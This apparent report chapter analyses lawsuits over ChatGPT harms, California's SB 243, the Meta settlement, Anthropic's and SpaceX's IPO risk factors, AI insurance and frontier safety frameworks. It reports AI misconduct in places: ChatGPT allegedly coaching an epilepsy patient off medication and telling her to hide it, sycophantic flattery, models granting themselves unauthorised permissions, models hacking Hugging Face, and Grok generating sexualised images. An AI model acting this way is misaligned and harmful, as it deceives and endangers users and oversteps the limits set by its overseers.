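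Language models also complicate the question of a safer design. An engineer can point to the part of a car that failed, but nobody writes a chatbot's individual replies. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. The difficulty of locating a defect may not matter much, because OpenAI's own comparison favoured GPT-5 over GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations, and the families can offer the newer model as the safer design. They would still have to show that OpenAI could have built something similar in time. California doesn't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, but it does allow such evidence under strict liability, which gives OpenAI another reason to insist that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

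Users who survived may face a separate obstacle. Mondaq's defence-side article describes a December 2025 ruling in which a federal judge dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because product liability in New York requires physical injury. California courts need not follow the ruling, but OpenAI could use the same argument against people who say ChatGPT caused their delusions but who were not physically injured.

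### Suits by people who never used the chatbot

Some plaintiffs sue over violence by a ChatGPT user against someone else. The bank representing Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, before he killed her and himself in August 2025. Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both cases continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm.

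OpenAI also faces suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

The largest group of lawsuits, 41 in all, concerns Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where a ChatGPT user killed eight people on 10 February 2026, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the attacker's first account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed that account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the attacker went on using ChatGPT. The plaintiffs, who include the government of British Columbia, allege that two employees had found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI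 says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

The detector worked in that case, so a test of it would have recorded a success. The dispute is over what people did with the result. The alleged failure came when the company overruled employees who had raised a concern, as happened with the testers who thought the April 2025 update felt wrong.

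One widower argues that OpenAI had the same duty as a psychotherapist. Since a 1976 case, California therapists who learn that a patient threatens somebody have had to take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist, that the chats are protected speech, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 17 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley plans to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia and a request from the publisher of the Wall Street Journal to unseal the records.

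### Florida and the eight states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging product liability and failure to warn. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. All nine cases are at an early stage, and none is known to have a trial date.

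The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises their claim as being that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. The states also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

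Consumer protection law avoids some of the families' difficulties. It generally covers services as well as goods, so it matters much less whether ChatGPT is a product. A state that accuses a company of deception has to show that the company made misleading claims that mattered to consumers, but it doesn't usually have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

Eight states use OpenAI's reputation and internal culture as evidence that it misled the public. They describe its largely abandoned nonprofit status and its unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research as parts of a façade, and they cite whistleblowers to show that the company knew of the dangers. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint that safety work was short of computing power, which looked then like a dispute between managers, helps their argument two years later. A court may find these promises too vague or too remote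 from the product to support the claim, since few parents chose ChatGPT because of a research budget.

OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

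### The Wan complaint and OpenAI's own rules

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer, had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. She died on or about 12 February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. In October her parents sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a day-by-day plan for her to stop her seizure medication in about 25 days, without any doctor's approval. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they also allege that the chatbot advised her not to tell her doctor about the reduction and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed it.

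The parents' argument draws on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI ranks these rules by authority. Some are fixed, while others are defaults that a business building on the model, or in some cases the user, can override. The parents point out that the rule against reproducing copyrighted text is fixed, while the guidance against giving regulated medical advice has lower authority. They conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" and chose to use it for copyright.

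This evidence helps a plaintiff. To prove a design defect, the family must show that a feasible alternative existed, and OpenAI's own rulebook describes one that was already in use for another subject. To prove negligence, they must show that OpenAI had considered the danger, and the medical rule shows that it had. The Raines had made a similar comparison a year earlier, complaining that ChatGPT always refused some copyright requests but only had to take extra care with requests about suicide.

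The ranking doesn't prove that OpenAI valued copyright above lives, because there are good reasons to treat the two subjects differently. A rule's authority depends partly on how easy it is to apply without mistakes. Refusing to reproduce a novel does almost no harm, but the company says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If only 1% of them asked about a prescription, a fixed refusal would turn away more than 3 million people, including some who wanted to know whether two drugs were safe together.

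That is a better answer to a demand to ban all medical advice than to the facts alleged here. OpenAI could have set a much narrower rule, such as never planning the withdrawal of a seizure drug without a doctor, or never advising a patient to hide a change from one. Few users would have lost anything. A less flattering explanation for the ranking is legal exposure. American copyright owners can claim up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, without proving a loss, and in 2025 many of them were already suing OpenAI. Companies tend to make firm rules where they expect to be sued, and medical advice had produced few suits. More have followed. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports one by a Florida pastor who says ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung.

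Ford had a similar experience in a 1978 trial over the Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. The plaintiff's lawyers used Ford's own crash tests and cost estimates to show that it knew about the danger and about cheap ways to fix it. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Any company that ranks its risks creates this kind of record. If the Wan family wins on this argument, other developers may publish less about their models' rules, which would make it harder for outsiders to criticise the rankings before somebody is hurt.

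Causation may be easier to argue here than in the suicide cases. According to the complaint, Wan's medication level after death was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. People with epilepsy who take their medication can also die suddenly, but uncontrolled seizures greatly raise the risk. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died.

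### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and launched them at the end of September 2025. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off memory or voice. Linked teenagers also get a version with less graphic and romantic content. If the system detects signs of acute distress, trained staff review the conversation and may alert the parent. In January 2026 OpenAI added software that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies the teenage settings to anyone it classifies as a minor.

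The company says its version of ChatGPT for teenagers has safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day. The average would still be under 15 minutes if one teenager in 100 spent three hours a day on it and the others spent 13 minutes.

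The early independent tests were discouraging. In August 2025, before the new controls, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and judged more than half of 1,200 answers harmful. In October, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post bypassed the parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. A warning about a worrying conversation took about a day to reach him as the parent. The age-estimating software should make Fowler's trick less effective, because it uses the user's behaviour as well as the account's settings. But these tests are more than a year old and don't show how well the present system works. In November 2025, Character Technologies took the simpler step of stopping users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

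California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is aimed mainly at this problem. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Operators must make clear that the user is talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

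The Raine case shows how little some of the law's requirements might achieve. OpenAI says that ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, so it may already have been doing what the law's most specific suicide provision requires. A teenager who talked to a chatbot for two hours every night would never reach the three-hour reminder. The general duty to have a protocol is stronger, but lawmakers let operators decide much of what the protocol contains.

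SB 243's enforcement provisions may matter more than its other rules. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports would give researchers yearly counts from several companies, though a high count could reflect either more users in distress or a more sensitive detection system. A second California law, AB 316, bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

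### The Meta settlement

The eight states' suits resemble an earlier campaign against Meta, which ended in August 2026 with the largest settlement of its kind. Meta agreed to settle just after attorneys general from four states began a trial in Oakland over harm to children (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, 2026, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*). Courts can enforce the new limits on how Facebook and Instagram treat teenagers.

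Meta counts only about 70% of its $18 billion total as guaranteed. It will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks like Meta's, and pay a matching share, Fortune (2026) reported. The condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to rivals with looser rules and gives the states a reason to pursue those rivals. OpenAI's call for industry-wide policies suggests it would want something similar.

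Critics disagree about whether the settlement does too little or too much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, in *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, welcomes the design changes but objects that Meta can leave key engagement-maximising features on by default. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the age checks will also apply to adults. That is a real drawback, and a chatbot that estimates age from conversations would have to analyse more intimate material than most social media posts.

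The settlement does not prove that the states would have won, but juries have shown some willingness to blame design. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury in the separate Los Angeles case over a teenage girl's mental health awarded $4.2 million against Meta. That is tiny compared with the settlement, but thousands of similar awards would add up to a substantial sum.

Time limits would only partly carry over to chatbots. A one-hour limit would not affect the average teenager on ChatGPT, although it would restrict the heaviest users, who worry researchers most. It would do little about a harmful 20-minute conversation. To prevent that, an agreement would have to regulate what the model writes, and EFF already objects that Meta's settlement seems to let attorneys general enforce restrictions on content. A company can agree to such terms, but a state that tried to impose them on OpenAI in court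 would have to overcome the First Amendment defence that Garcia's settlement left undecided.

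## How Anthropic's share prospectus lists these risks

Securities law requires a company to describe possible harm when it first offers shares to the public. Anthropic did so on 26 October 2026, when it published its S-1, the registration statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before a stock market listing. Risk takes up 93 of its 335 pages, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News.

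### What a risk factor has to tell investors

The SEC requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares a speculative or risky investment, and to explain how each one affects the company or the shares. It discourages warnings that would fit any company, and requires any that are included to appear at the end under a separate heading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may never happen, judges consider both how likely it is and how large it would be, a test the Supreme Court adopted in 1988.

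Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion thinks its chatbot contributes to 20 deaths a year and expects to settle each case for $10 million. The settlements would cost $200 million a year, or 0.02% of the company's value, and few investors would care. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that the deaths become a national scandal, customers leave and the company loses 5% of its value. The expected loss from the scandal is $5 billion a year, 25 times the cost of the settlements. A lawyer drafting the risk factors would give most space to the scandal, although the number of deaths is the same with or without it.

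A risk's materiality therefore depends on how much it could cost investors, whatever its cause. Unlike the old bank guidance, this standard covers a dispute among directors or an accident at a rival if either could do the company enough harm.

Companies have a strong reason to list their risks thoroughly. Buyers who lose money can sue if the registration statement misstated or omitted something material, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the officers who signed it are liable too, unless they can show that they took reasonable care. A long list of warnings protects all of them, because investors have little ground to complain about a danger that the company described. A company may therefore list a risk without thinking it likely, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out.

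### Reputation

Anthropic's most specific warning about its reputation concerns the Pentagon. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, because customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

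Testing Claude could not have found this risk, because the dispute is about what Anthropic would not let the military do with it. Nor could testing have found the risks involving the company's leaders. Nolan lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risk factors. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, Anthropic writes that its executives' statements and values have already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators. It fears investigations, selective enforcement, unfair treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff.

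Anthropic also warns about accidents at other companies, which testing its own models cannot prevent. It writes that even if its own models do no harm, a serious incident involving any frontier AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and a sweeping regulatory response. This nearly happened three months before Anthropic filed, when OpenAI's experimental models hacked Hugging Face.

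A company's reputation can suffer even if its model has done no real harm. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports a warning that if people merely see a model as manipulative, that could lead to public concern, lawsuits and reputational damage.

### Staff and culture

The press accounts of Anthropic's filing describe employees mainly as people the company might lose or through whom secrets might leak. The Associated Press puts the difficulty of keeping key staff among the mundane risks found in almost any prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds two less ordinary ones, that spies could get jobs at Anthropic under false identities and that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data.

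Investors have good reason to care about retention, since Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and $35 billion of revenue over the previous 12 months, or $6.6 million per employee. But a safety researcher's departure can cost investors very little and still remove the person most likely to notice a problem or object to a launch. Judging risks by their materiality to investors accounts for the cost of replacing her much better than for the loss of her objections.

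Anthropic acknowledges disagreement inside the company. It writes that concerns about catastrophic or existential risk exist "within our organization" and that staff have debated whether its models might have moral status. Jacob Coxon's resignation seven weeks earlier had already made the concerns about risk hard to deny. Culture also matters a great deal in deciding when to release a model. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), the company says it has to judge when a model has been tested enough for release, cannot guarantee that it will judge correctly, and could damage its brand if it gets this wrong. OpenAI made that kind of mistake with GPT-4o in April 2025, when it overrode its testers' unease. An investor would want to know who at Anthropic can delay a launch and how often anyone has done so.

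A newer problem is that Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work" and introduce weaknesses into future models. Claude therefore does some of the work of finding its own problems.

The prospectus is more precise about who controls the company. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Public shareholders will therefore have little say if they think managers are ignoring safety concerns. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

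### Effects on users

The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors regular use of its product could affect "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" in ways that are "not yet fully understood". Anthropic adds that minors may be more susceptible to harmful content. According to IBTimes UK, the prospectus also says that Anthropic's models could influence people at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and that children who get around the minimum age of 18 may be more vulnerable to manipulation or overreliance.

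The statement that effects are uncertain is a fair summary of the research so far, but an investor would learn more from Anthropic's own measurements of Claude's sycophancy, which it had published earlier in the year.

The New Republic criticizes Anthropic for admitting this uncertainty while relying on individual users to grow. The company calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home recommend it at work, where the larger contracts are. The magazine acknowledges that Anthropic has invested heavily in safe design. Calling customers test subjects is harsh but has some basis, because Anthropic itself says that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, when it might have to withdraw or retrain a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

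### Detail and boilerplate

Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. In a Hacker News discussion started by newsomix9xl (2026), commenters argued over whether a warning about public hostility was routine, and one recalled that Uber had told investors about its fights over taxi licensing and minimum wage laws. Thezvi found much of Anthropic's text repetitive and pro forma.

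The prospectus gives the most detail on events that have already happened, such as the Pentagon dispute and models "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Its warnings about staff, brand and wellbeing mostly describe what could go wrong and might then hurt the business. Its treatment of existential risk falls somewhere between the two. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that this risk was a matter of governance, "not an ordinary technology risk". Thezvi objects that Anthropic mentions it only briefly and in the passive voice, as a concern that people have raised. Amodei has been much more direct elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

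### SpaceX and Grok's "Spicy" mode

SpaceX is a useful comparison because it became an AI company shortly before filing, when it bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. It published its S-1 on 20 May 2026, about three months after the purchase. Risk factors took up 38 of the filing's more than 250 pages.

At the start of the year, users of X had asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in underwear or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Governments condemned X, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and victims sued. X first limited the image feature to paying subscribers and later restricted edits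 of real people.

SpaceX told investors that it faced allegations of this kind. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), a machine-written summary, says SpaceX disclosed that Grok had made the images, which goes further than SpaceX did. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that, as of December 2025, the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images.

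SpaceX also named specific product features as risks. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes its description of Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings". In the longer extract on Hacker News, SpaceX lists reputational harm first and "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" some way after it. If a bank's validator wrote this about a credit model, they would expect the bank to restrict or fix the model. A risk factor only obliges SpaceX to tell investors, and the company can go on selling both modes.

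Legal reporters still learned a good deal from SpaceX's securities filing. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, calls its disclosures about Grok "unvarnished". But SOC Investment Group, an investor organisation, complained that SpaceX had left out information about xAI, including whether it had considered testing xAI's assets for a loss of value (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). SpaceX was also much vaguer about Elon Musk than about Grok, saying that his actions and statements could have "a positive or negative impact" on the business.

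OpenAI, which faces most of the lawsuits over harm to users, has not yet published any risk factors. It confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC in June 2026 and must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing shares to investors. Altman said in September that the listing had been delayed to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and the company had still not set a date by 5 December.

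The prospect of a listing is already affecting OpenAI's priorities. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff on 3 December that a listing would bring more scrutiny of the company's business figures, and that most projects should aim for results within about six months (NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026)). Safety research rarely produces results that quickly.

### What insurers will cover

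Anthropic tells investors that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also says that insurance for some AI liabilities may be unavailable on reasonable terms, or at all. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage at length.

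Besides the size of the losses, insurers face the risk that many will happen at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million through an AI failure. If the failures are unrelated, their insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $170 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and one fault makes them all fail together, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but about once a century the insurer owes $10 billion at once. It would have to hold far more capital for the same premiums.

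Anthropic already has more ordinary uninsured losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that it has promised some customers unlimited compensation for certain claims, and that insuring its directors is becoming more expensive. The Federal Trade Commission has also sent it an investigative demand.

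Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That is about 48 per state, and an insurer may file the same wording in many states, so there are probably far fewer than 2,369 distinct exclusions. The count also doesn't show how many policies contain them.

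The wording of an insurance policy's AI exclusion can decide whether the insurer or the customer pays. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot writes a menu that leaves out an allergen, and a diner falls ill. If the policy excludes only claims "for" harm caused by AI output, the restaurant can argue that it is covered because the claim is for serving unsafe food. If the policy excludes every claim "arising out of" the use of generative AI, which courts usually read broadly, the restaurant will probably have to pay. Special AI policies can cover such claims, but Bloomberg Law notes that some apply only to a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

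Harm to users' mental health could easily go uninsured. Cyber insurance covers losses such as data breaches and usually excludes bodily injury, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report. A company with an AI exclusion in its general policy might therefore have no cover for a death that a family blames on its chatbot. Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh argues against treating AI as a separate category, since the harms that occur through it are of familiar kinds. Kim's approach would suit the families better, because an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay.

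### Harm to the public as harm to the share price

The obvious criticism is that such a list counts harm to the public only when investors would lose money from it. Anthropic's users appear in it as possible plaintiffs or as a cause of bad publicity. Extinction is the clearest example of the problem. Thezvi jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. A shareholder would lose no more than in an ordinary bankruptcy, because she can't lose more than she paid for her shares.

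A prospectus is written for investors, so it is unfair to expect much else from it. Defenders of Anthropic's prospectus can also argue that it is more candid than a safety policy. The State of AI stresses that the company's officers and directors had to sign it, whereas nobody faces the same liability for a podcast interview. A federal appeals court also let shareholders' suits proceed against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 over risk factors that presented data problems as possibilities when they had already happened. These rulings give Anthropic a reason to write that its models have got around restrictions, not just that they might.

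But the law mainly punishes leaving risks out or understating them, and adding another warning does a company almost no harm. As a result, a reader can't tell from the 93 pages which risks worry the board most. Investors do not seem to have been put off. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. After an early dip below that price, the shares were trading 45% above it by 3 December (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026)). Most of what Anthropic disclosed about AI's dangers was already public, so investors may have factored it into the price before reading the prospectus.

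If Anthropic has understated Claude's effects on mental health, securities law also gives a claim only to shareholders who lost money, not to a user who became ill. That user could still quote the passage in a product liability suit to show that the company knew about the danger when it sold her the product, as Bowen Wan's parents did with OpenAI's rules for its models.

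## Where existing frameworks place the cases, and why they fit badly

A prospectus ranks harms by what they could cost shareholders. Governments, researchers and AI developers have written frameworks that start from harm to the public, which should suit these cases better. Several were published after the events and could not have prevented them, so the useful test is whether a company that followed the frameworks would have caught the problem in time.

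### Frameworks written for AI

The broadest framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, published in January 2023 for voluntary use. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*. In practice, a company decides who is responsible for AI risks, works out who will use a system and how it could hurt them, tests for those harms, and chooses which to deal with first. NIST's examples of harm include damage to an organisation's reputation, and under "govern" it asks for a culture in which staff think critically and put safety first.

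NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion profile for generative AI, lists 12 risks that such systems create or make worse. They include help with weapons, invented facts (which NIST calls confabulation) and "human-AI configuration", which covers people who trust a system too much, depend on it or become emotionally entangled with it. Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024) singled out this risk in May, when the profile was still a draft and five months before Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's death.

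Peter Slattery and colleagues published the MIT AI Risk Repository in August 2024. It catalogues more than 700 risks from 43 earlier lists, sorted by cause and subject. It includes emotional dependence under overreliance and unsafe use, and has a separate heading for governance failures. A company can use it to check for risks it has missed, but the repository prescribes no tests.

Frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers publish rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and limiting models that reach set thresholds, are much narrower. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk passes five tests. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be severe, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new,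 meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development.

Emotional reliance on a chatbot would pass some of these tests. The path to harm is plausible, OpenAI now measures how its models respond to it, and no product in 2021 offered hundreds of millions of people a confidant at any hour. It probably fails the last test, because dependence builds over months and the company can change the model in the meantime. Severity is the hardest to judge. If ChatGPT's answers led to death or grave injury for one in 10,000 of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, about 6,000 people a year would be affected. At one in a million, the figure would be about 60, and no study can yet distinguish between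 these rates.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it updated its risk framework on 15 April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category (Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). The company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It moved persuasion to its Model Spec and its misuse investigations. Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were critical. The latest Model Spec, from October 2026, lists human agency and care among its five core values, though OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the spec (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

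Ten days after dropping persuasion from its framework, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The old persuasion tests would probably have missed the problem anyway, because they measured whether a model could change people's minds, and the updated model mostly praised what people already thought. The framework also covers incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, so a change of personality would not have triggered it.

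OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face and it found that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security, but none concerning users' wellbeing. In November, its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed the same three tracked categories.

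Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, treats influence over people as a possible severe risk. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. It covers models that "could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). To test for this, researchers record volunteers' attitudes, randomly assign them to use no AI, an AI, or an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, and then measure what they believe and do. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classifies it as misuse, which fits a fraudster or a propagandist but not the wellbeing lawsuits, where the plaintiffs blame the chatbot's own design.

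The EU's approach is wider. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code describes manipulation as a strategic effort aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society, and write scenarios for how each could arise (ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025)). A chatbot that worsened many users' mental health could count as one of these other risks, but the developer would have to identify it.

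The EU code also calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One of its suggested signs is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. The AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents, including deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly caused.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian rules, and its section on harmful manipulation brings persuasion back into the company's risk documents. The threshold for a systemic risk is still high. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that such a risk is one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

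### The frameworks against the cases

In the table below, "covered" means a framework names the kind of problem and calls for a check that could have found it beforehand. "Partly" means it does one of these, or comes close. The table uses the 2011 bank guidance because its replacement excludes generative AI and would score "absent" throughout.

| Framework | Galactica | Board crisis | Departures | GPT-4o update | Wellbeing suits |
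|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance (2011) | Covered: independent checks of accuracy | Absent: no model output involved | Partly: reviewers need standing, but no check on why they leave | Partly: tests on new data, but none for flattery | Absent: counts harm to the bank |
| NIST framework and profile | Covered: invented facts are a listed risk | Absent: takes working leadership for granted | Partly: asks for a safety-first culture, with no measure of it | Partly: lists overreliance but not flattery | Covered: lists emotional entanglement and advice to self-harm |
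| MIT repository | Partly: heading for false information | Partly: heading for governance failure | Absent: no heading for treatment of staff | Partly: heading for overreliance | Partly: heading includes emotional dependence |
| Preparedness Framework | Absent: far below severe harm | Absent: concerns decisions about models | Partly: staff can report breaches | Absent: persuasion dropped | Absent: deaths one at a time |
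| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Absent: errors are not manipulation | Absent: measures models only | Absent: measures models only | Absent: flattery confirms beliefs | Partly: measures influence, but assumes misuse |
| EU code and AI Act | Absent: model too small | Partly: calls for clear oversight roles | Partly: describes a healthy risk culture | Partly: manipulation but not flattery | Partly: deaths reported afterwards |

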